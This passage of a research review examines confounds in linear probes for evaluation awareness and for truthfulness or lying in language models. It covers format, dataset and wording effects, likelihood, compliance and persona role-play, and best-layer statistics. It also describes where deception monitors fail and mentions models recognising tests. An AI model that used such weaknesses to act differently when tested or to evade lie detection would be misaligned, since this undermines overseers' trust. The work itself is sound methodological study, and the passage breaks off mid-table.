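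In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct internally represents the distinction between evaluation and deployment. They built their main probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe was the difference-of-means direction at the answer. Because both answers followed the same questions, the questions themselves could not shape the direction.

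They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They took this as evidence that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations.

But length and special characters are a weak text baseline, and the test prompts were not paired. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the test items in this set as artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items as real user requests. Surface form alone largely separates the two classes, and a direction built to carry no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of each published score that Noël examined.

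The original results give a similar reason for caution, because a probe with no examples about testing did almost as well as one built for the purpose. Nguyen and colleagues built this second probe from true-or-false questions about general facts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.795 on the same prompts. That is 0.021 below the main probe, a gap of about one standard error for a single AUROC on 400 prompts. They also noticed that the main probe tended to mistake users' mathematics questions for tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

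The main probe flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that models may recognise such tests as artificial. But if the probe responds to format, the percentages may reflect how researchers write their tests more than whether models recognise them as artificial.

*PRISM* (2026) found that a text baseline could match another published probe. Abdelnabi and Salem had trained that probe on Qwen3-32B's activations, averaged over sentences of its reasoning that a second model had marked as showing test awareness, and reported 95.1% accuracy. A bag-of-words classifier reached 96.5% on the same sentences, with "test", "hypothetical" and "testing" among its strongest features. The data contained a real and a hypothetical version of each prompt, and *PRISM* also found that 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their other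 version in the training set. Putting both versions in the same split and removing duplicates lowered the baseline only to 96.0%, so this leak does not explain the baseline's accuracy.

### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova tested whether format could explain apparent evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She used a crossed design, which varied a prompt's format separately from whether it was a test. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The free-form tests were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

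Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for user prompts. Devbunova balanced the two groups for length using 30 bins, which gave 1,076 of each. The ordinary probe was trained on only these two groups, as most earlier probes were. The paired probe was trained on 80% of the data from all four groups and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged as tests at layer 24.

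| Group | Source | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, free-form | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real request, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Real request, free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ordinary probe has a label effect of 2 points and a format effect of 97, almost exactly like the idealised format probe. Training on all four groups nearly reverses this, giving a label effect of 96 and a format effect of 3. The results were similar at the other layers.

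When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts in a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, the ordinary probe flagged almost none of them, so formal language was not responsible for the format effect. Some benchmark rewrites had accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect. The probe flagged 55% to 70% of the rewrites before Devbunova corrected this error and 94% to 95% afterwards.

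Format is legitimate evidence that a prompt is a test, so the 94.5% does not show that the model is unaware of being tested. Most multiple-choice questions that a language model receives probably come from tests, and a careful human reader might also mistake a rewritten prompt for a test. If the model makes the same inference, the ordinary probe could be tracking the model's belief correctly even when that belief is wrong. The experiment does show that accuracy on benchmark questions and user prompts cannot distinguish such a belief from a response to the layout.

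### Recognising tests or recognising datasets

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned context once format no longer predicted the label. But all the real requests started as ShareGPT prompts and none of the tests did, so the probe could have relied on source instead.

A linear probe could produce the whole pattern without any feature for testing. Suppose it adds 1 point for benchmark format, adds 2 for the style of MuTual dialogues, subtracts 2 for DeepSeek-V3's way of rewriting prompts, and flags anything above 0.5:

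| Group | Format | MuTual | Rewriting | Total | Flagged as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| MuTual dialogues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Rewritten user prompts | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Original user prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The random 80/20 split would not expose this, because every dataset appears on both sides. Length could help too, because Devbunova matched it only for the benchmark questions and the original user prompts. The MuTual turns were shorter and the rewritten prompts slightly longer.

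The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue may contain nothing that marks it as part of a test, and Devbunova calls this group an approximation. A probe that still labels every such line correctly has probably learned to recognize MuTual text. The results on new data also suggest this. Neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also tests. A probe that detected testing in general should have flagged at least some of them, unless the model itself represents them as real requests.

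In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to a range of open models and scored the models' own judgements. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which the paired probe was nearly perfect, scored 0.491, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. The model may have information that it doesn't express, but dataset recognition is the simpler explanation for the gap, because the probe was trained on labelled examples from each dataset and the model was not.

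A second result in the same paper seems to favour hidden information, but the probes could be detecting what the prompts are about. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. The rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that the internal signal does not depend on format. However, the rewording was meant to preserve the meaning of each prompt, and the two classes differ in subject matter as well as format.

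Holding out whole datasets would be a better test of the paired probe. For example, the probe could be trained without GSM8K and MuTual, then tested on both, along with user prompts taken from another collection and rewritten by a different model. If the probe had learned to recognise the sources of its training data, its accuracy should drop sharply.

### Matched prompts with different introductions

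Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work instead of benchmark data. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. The probe is again a difference-of-means direction, taken at the last token.

Heidari and colleagues then tested it on user prompts from WildChat and questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, neither of which they had used to construct it. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They report that random directions, used as a control, did not account for the result.

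This is the best evidence so far that a direction for "someone is evaluating me" carries over to real test prompts. The probe was trained on sixteen pairs with identical tasks, so it can't have learned what MASK or multiple-choice questions look like. Its scores are much lower than the paired probe's, but here that is a reason to trust them more.

The pairs control how the probe is built, but not how it is tested. MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and the direction might overlap with one of those differences by accident. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was also below 0.5, so the direction ranked benchmark questions as more like real use than actual user prompts. In the largest model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance afterwards. A stable representation of being tested would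 probably behave more consistently, and reporting the best layer makes the result look more consistent than it is.

The wording of the introductions is also a confound, because any label has to be expressed in particular words. Noël measured how much the wording matters by pairing each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, while keeping the tasks the same. Each of the 36 pairs gave a difference-of-means direction in each of ten models.

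Two directions computed from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of introductions, the average fell to 0.37. Of the variation in the directions, 27% was common to all the introductions, 40% was specific to the wording of the evaluation introduction, and 32% was specific to the wording of the ordinary-use introduction. The wording can even determine whether evaluation awareness appears to rise or fall with model size.

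Adding more tasks would do little to improve such a probe, since a single task already recovered nearly the same direction as the full set. It should help to add more introductions, because averaging over them strengthens what they have in common. A researcher could build the direction from many differently worded pairs, check it on held-out wordings, and then score it on a test set where user requests and benchmark questions each appear in both formats.

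## Separating truth from likelihood, compliance and role-play

Truth is harder to vary separately from its confounds than whether a request is real, because a researcher can put a real request into benchmark format but cannot make "Krasnodar is in South Africa" true by rewording it. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones. A model that answers truthfully is usually also following its instructions and answering in its ordinary assistant role rather than as a character. A truth probe could therefore be detecting probability, compliance or the assistant role instead of truth.

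### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing a value in a table of facts with one from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They expected models to represent whether a statement is true because its truth affects the text that follows. For example, a text is more likely to mention a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement.

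"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" trains a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing. Its accuracy averaged 71% with the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, so wording alone explains little of the result. The paper also tests likelihood by comparing the probability OPT-6.7b assigns to each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". This method was 56% accurate. It cancels out length and word frequency, but it doesn't show how well a classifier would do if it relied only on "1" being a more probable ending than "34".

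Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works on yes/no questions:

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record both activations.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the two words no longer separate the versions.
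3. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

$$[p^+ - (1-p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when its prompts began with wrongly answered questions, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

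But the formula isn't specific to truth. Any property that holds for exactly one version of each question can bring the loss to zero, since both terms vanish when $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. If every prompt also quoted a bystander's opinion, "agrees with the bystander" would satisfy the formula as well as "is true" does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the most prominent feature left after step 2 removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge.

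CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that swapped true and false would have looked like a success.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements and difference-of-means probes, and concluded that large enough language models represent truth linearly. Linear probes do very well on these datasets. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black put the best achievable AUROC on held-out statements at about 0.98.

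### Negated statements

Suppose a probe detects only whether a city and a country belong together. It will rank "Krasnodar is in Russia" above "Krasnodar is in South Africa" and look like a perfect truth probe. But it will get every negated statement wrong, because it will also rank "Krasnodar is not in Russia" above "Krasnodar is not in South Africa".

Levinstein and Herrmann found real probes that behaved partly like this. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the probes on simple changes such as negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy dropped by roughly 20%.

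Bürger and colleagues answered the objection in 2024 by training on affirmative and negated statements together. In an equal mixture, "these names belong together" matches the truth on only half of the examples, so it no longer helps the probe. But the mixture doesn't separate truth from likelihood or compliance. A model asked to state a fact complies by stating a true one, whether or not the sentence is negated.

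### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues tested such probes on role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They assembled 1,486 questions on which one of 15 personas would contradict the facts. The personas include a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered every question twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once as the persona. For instance, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

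The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the persona would believe the answer. They do this because a user receives the same false information either way.

In this form, the system prompt alone predicts the label. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe that only detected "You are a helpful assistant" would have an AUROC of 1. Likelihood also helps predict the label, because the honest answer was more probable in 83.1% of pairs.

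The researchers removed the first clue by placing both answers after the persona's prompt, as though the conspiracy theorist had given each of them, so the prompt is identical for both. They call this shared-persona prefill. The truthful answer is now out of character, which makes it both less likely and less compliant than the false one, so a probe that tracked likelihood or compliance instead of truth would favor the false answer.

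### Tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Shared-persona prefill reverses several things at once, so the team also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one confound:

- *Likelihood*: the model sees 16 rounds of simple questions in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, nearly all of which are answered falsely. The last question is whether 11 is a prime number. In every test pair, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one.
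- *Persona belief*: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt explicitly allows an answer that disagrees with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief, and the false answer, 13, matches it.
- *Compliance*: the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

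The table shows AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. "Original prompts" means that each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
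| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328 under a shared persona, which means it ranks the false answer as more honest about two times out of three. Unfamiliar text can't be the main reason, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the team placed both answers after the *assistant* prompt, where one of them was again an answer the model would not normally have given.

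The probe may instead be detecting the persona's insincerity. A conspiracy theorist who calls the landing real is lying, because he believes it was faked. The persona-belief test should reveal this. The probe passes that test with 0.993, but this doesn't rule the explanation out, because a sentence about Nora's arithmetic may affect the activations much less than an instruction to be a staunch conspiracy theorist.

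Truth and compliance are exact opposites on this test, so their AUROCs sum to one, as in the ally-and-rival game. DolusChat's AUROC of 0.032 for truth therefore corresponds to 0.968 for compliance. Of the earlier probes the team tested, only one scored above 0.5, and that one ranked answers backwards on the original prompts.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance and likelihood partly explain the failures under a shared persona. The evidence for compliance is mixed. The DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score but does better than any other earlier probe under a shared persona, where the truthful answer also disobeys the prompt. Following a bracket rule and staying in character may be quite different things inside the model. A correct sum in the wrong brackets is also a faulty response to the request, so a probe for faulty responses would be correct to flag it.

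### A probe trained against the confounds

The new probe is trained on the same affirmative and negated facts, plus a third kind of example in which obeying the system prompt means answering falsely. For instance, the prompt orders the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The label follows the facts, so "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the prompt. The true answer is also improbable, since the model put more than 99% of the probability on the false one. Truth and compliance now disagree on a third of the training examples.

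The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are no surprise, because they trained the probe on examples that separate those confounds from truth. The score of 0.976 under a shared persona is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. On the two Gemma models, the probe scored 0.900 and 0.988.

Much of the improvement on Llama came from the simpler change of reading a different token. The original facts probe read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607 under a shared persona. Reading the token that marks the end of the model's turn raised this to 0.898, and the forced answers later raised it to about 0.976. The forced answers mattered far more on Gemma 4, where the facts probe scored 0.215 without them, compared with 0.988 for the new probe.

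The Gemma 4 results also show that the list of confounds is incomplete. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under a shared persona. Something other than those three confounds must have lowered its score, and the team expects that further confounds could affect the new probe too. The new probe's weakest results were all on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.693 for a wizard from Harry Potter.

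In the persona test, the team dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the labels "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" match on all the remaining questions. This suits their definition of lying, but we can't tell from the probe's score whether the probe would recognise a falsehood that the model sincerely repeats.

### Does role-play change what a model represents as true?

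Sturgeon and colleagues separated truth from a persona's beliefs more cleanly. For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and others that they would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Both sets are false today, so a difference between them can't come from truth. They also wrote true statements of both kinds, so the full design crosses truth with the persona's beliefs.

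They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then measured how far training the model moved the falsehoods' scores towards 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, along with how often the model maintained a false claim when challenged.

| Training | Shift in the probe's score | Stood by the claim |
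|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer pairs in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Its row is not directly comparable with the others because its shift was measured on statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Still, light role-play training changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe's score.

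The studies tested different probes, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the collapse of the "Did you lie?" probe. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain facts. The other study's similar facts probe also held up under a shared persona on the same Llama model, scoring 0.885. But it scored 0.215 on Gemma 4, so this may not hold for every model.

The rescaled scores also suggest that the probe responds to more than truth. After the light training, falsehoods that the personas believed scored 0.43. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements. Likelihood could explain this higher starting score, because claims that educated people once accepted are plausible and appear often in books. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track likelihood or coherence. They do have evidence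 that it doesn't simply detect what the persona would endorse, because the direction separating the two kinds of falsehood has a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction.

### Recalling a fact or getting it right

When a model makes an error in its ordinary role, the truth differs from what the model would normally say, so such errors can show which of the two a probe tracks. On these errors, Lu's correctness probes tended to follow the model's own judgement. One explanation, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, is that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and recall can produce a wrong answer.

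Llama-3-8B might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. For an obscure person, it has little information to use and may produce a plausible city at random. To separate the two kinds of error, the team stopped later tokens from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows how well each method distinguished correct answers from each kind of error.

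| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, so most of the probe's success there could come from recognising obscure subjects. Page views don't help detect associated errors, and the probe does much worse on them. A single test that mixed both kinds of error would hide this difference, because unassociated errors outnumber associated ones by about five to one.

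Even the 0.69 may overstate how well the probe detects truth. By definition, associated errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half of the correct answers also exceed that average, and that these depend on the subject as much as the errors do. A probe that detected only dependence on the subject would then have an AUROC of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Matching correct answers to errors by their dependence on the subject would show whether any signal for truth remains.

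The team also tried to train the model to refuse when it would otherwise make an error. It refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that type, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those. This fits the probe results, although a failure to learn from 1,000 examples doesn't prove that the activations lack the information.

### One truth direction or several

If a probe detects truth in general, it should also work on tasks it was not trained on. Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well between the trivia datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only within their own field. Such probes can also use shortcuts in the questions, and those shortcuts probably differ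 between datasets, so poor transfer alone does not show that the model has several representations of truth.

The paper's title calls the truth directions orthogonal, which is too strong. Most of the cosine similarities were below 0.5, but two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance. Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

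Probes trained on six tasks still performed substantially worse when tested on the seventh, and a weighted sum of the six tasks' directions did not recover the seventh's. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. Adding up the separate probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. A linear probe can thus cover several tasks by combining a different signal for each, so a good average score on the tasks it was trained on is weak evidence that it has found a general signal.

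The successful transfers earlier in this section were mostly between simple statements on different topics. They support only the claim that a direction for the truth of short factual statements carries over from cities to companies. They don't show that the same direction can be used to identify a faulty step in a calculation.

### What grammar research did about likelihood

Linguists have faced a similar problem for decades in separating grammaticality from probability. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, but people often make mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and many correct sentences are improbable because they are long and strange. Two recent studies tested whether probes can separate the two properties.

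In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained a difference-of-means probe on data that reversed the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. They took grammatical sentences from the 20% to which a model assigned the lowest probability, and ungrammatical ones from the 20% to which it assigned the highest. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then do badly on ordinary test sentences. Across 25 models, the largest average drop in accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. Strengthening the usual relationship instead changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points, so it didn't reliably help.

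This is strong evidence against probability as the main explanation, although the signal is modest. Even in the five models with the clearest results, accuracy on English averaged only 66.6%.

Li and Kim also checked whether the probe detected general oddness. They built directions for properties such as plausibility and factual truth. In one version of the test, $\phi$ was the average of all these directions, and in another it was the single one most similar to the grammar direction $\theta$. They then removed the overlap with $\phi$ from $\theta$:

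$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

The adjusted probes worked about as well as before. This would mean little if the subtraction were too weak to matter, so a control test also subtracted a direction built from other grammar datasets. The probes could then no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*). The probes were better than sentence probability at recognising grammatical sentences but worse at recognising plausible ones. If the probes were only measuring probability, they should not show this reversal. The rank correlations between probe scores and log-probability were also fairly low, from 0.09 to 0.47.

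Yet a different linear probe could recover log-probability from the same models' activations, with an R-squared of 0.51 to 0.68 at the last token. The activations contained information about both grammaticality and likelihood, but the grammar probe relied mostly on grammaticality. Decoding likelihood from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that a truth probe uses it.

Researchers could train a truth probe as Li and Kim trained theirs, on improbable truths and probable falsehoods. They would draw many of the falsehoods from common misconceptions and many of the truths from little-known facts, and use the model's own probabilities to decide which to keep. The forced answers in the persona study also make the truth improbable, but through an instruction, so likelihood and compliance change together. Selecting plain statements by probability would test likelihood alone, provided that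 the subjects of the true and false statements appeared equally often in the training data.

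## Testing whether the result depends on the analyst's choices

A probe's score also depends on decisions that the researcher makes about the analysis, and papers often state only some of them:

- *Prompt wording*: how the examples used to build the probe express the label.
- *Layer*: which layer the researcher reads, and whether they picked it after seeing the scores.
- *Tokens*: whether the probe reads one token or pools several, for example by averaging them.
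- *Preprocessing*: which chat template surrounds the prompt, whether blank tokens count, and where long prompts are cut.
- *Random seed*: which examples end up in which part of the data.

Even choices that seem trivial can affect the result. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published probing procedure, all consistent with its description, that differed only in details such as blank tokens and line endings. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, over ten times as much as the choice of model. At one point in the project, saving a file changed its line endings, which alone reversed the sign of a main result.

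### The best of many layers

Suppose a researcher probes 32 layers of a model whose activations contain no information about the label, and tests each probe on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 AUROCs would average about 0.58, or about 0.60 if the researcher also flipped scores below 0.5, counting 0.40 as 0.60. Neighbouring layers in real models are similar, so choosing the best layer usually inflates the AUROC by less than this, but it still inflates it.

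Choosing a layer by its test score and then reporting that score is a form of circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the same data to select what to test and then to test it. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and score it once on the test data. A researcher who wants to report the best layer anyway should compare it with the best layer under random labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the basic permutation test for classifiers. For a best-layer score, it works as follows:

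1. Fit and score the probe at every layer, and call the best score $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels once, within groups if the examples come in groups, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on these labels, including any tuning, and keep the best layer's score.
4. Do this $B$ times, for example 999. As in the comparison with randomised networks, the p-value is the number of shuffles whose best score is at least $T$, plus 1, divided by $B+1$.

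The shuffle must be the same at every layer because neighbouring layers tend to succeed or fail together. Separate shuffles would treat 32 similar layers as 32 independent attempts, which makes the test too strict when the score comes from the best layer. With other scoring rules, separate shuffles can make the test too lenient. For example, *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) counts a signal as present only when five adjacent layers exceed their thresholds, and separate shuffles would underestimate how often this happens by chance.

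A correct shuffle test also repeats the selection step in every shuffle. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), doing this raised the score exceeded by chance 5% of the time from 0.676 to 0.715, so a score of 0.70 would have passed only if the selection step had not been repeated.

Adding 1 to the count prevents a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Without the 1, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

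Layer selection is a particular problem in comparisons of model size, because larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined a claim that the representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. Earlier work had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. With one standard similarity measure, the correlation between this best match and the language models' capability was 0.86. It fell to 0.45 when they calibrated the best match against shuffled data, which also corrected for the width of the activations. With a measure based on which items are nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, which still supports part of the original claim. They also found that correcting each pair of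 layers separately was not enough, because the maximum of the corrected scores still rose with the number of layers.

Heidari and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested whether their test-awareness probe predicts which prompts lead a model to say it is being tested. In one model, the probe's rank correlation reached 0.188 at its best layer. But a random direction reached 0.134 at its own best layer in that model, and random directions did better than the probe in four of the six models.

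### Which tokens to read

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, for 17 concepts and three models. Using the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, and the best method gave 0.780. These averages are close because every method did well on several easy concepts. For six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Changing how the direction was built made a larger difference, about 0.15. Agarwal chose each model's layer using plain averaging on the training data, to avoid favouring the eventual winner.

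Pooling can also go wrong if the researcher fits a direction on one kind of token and applies it to another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes fitting directions at the last token, then applying them to every token and keeping the highest score. This was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. A direction fitted to all the tokens might have done better. In the largest model that Heidari and colleagues tested, probes on the middle layers were close to chance at the last token but separated tests from user prompts when their scores were averaged over all tokens.

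In a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, changing the answer format had opposite effects depending on the choice of tokens. A researcher trained deception probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some deliberately wrong. The researcher then replaced each answer with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen option.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
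|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

An analyst who averaged the whole response would conclude that the probe had ranked the original answers backwards and that the simpler format helped, while one who read the last four tokens would conclude the opposite on both points. The researcher had chosen the four-token window on a different model, so they didn't pick it to produce this result. But each row uses its own probe, and the fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as the format, so the experiment doesn't show which difference between the answers caused the reversal.

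### Does awareness of being tested grow with model size?

Two studies used nearly the same method to answer this question and reported opposite trends. Each built its direction the way Nguyen and colleagues did, from about 200 questions with opposite answers, and scored it on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Both reported each model's best layer.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law and can therefore be forecast in larger models. The correlation between their scores and the logarithm of model size was +0.60, so size accounted for only about a third of the variance.

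In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as the models grew. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size works out to about −0.55. Manek also reported that the best layer moved from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones.

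The studies made different choices. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models because the models' results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen had been trained on benchmark questions. Manek included them after finding no sign that they had memorised these prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a direction that ranked the prompts backwards counted as awareness. For GPT-OSS-20B, the default chat template gave a much higher peak than two alternatives.

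### The same models with 36 pairs of introductions

To test whether wording alone could produce both trends, Noël took the direction from each of the 36 pairs of introductions described earlier and scored it on the same 400 prompts in four Qwen2.5 models.

The table shows three of the pairs, all with the same evaluation introduction, which tells the model that supervisors are monitoring the session. Each score is the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5.

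| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
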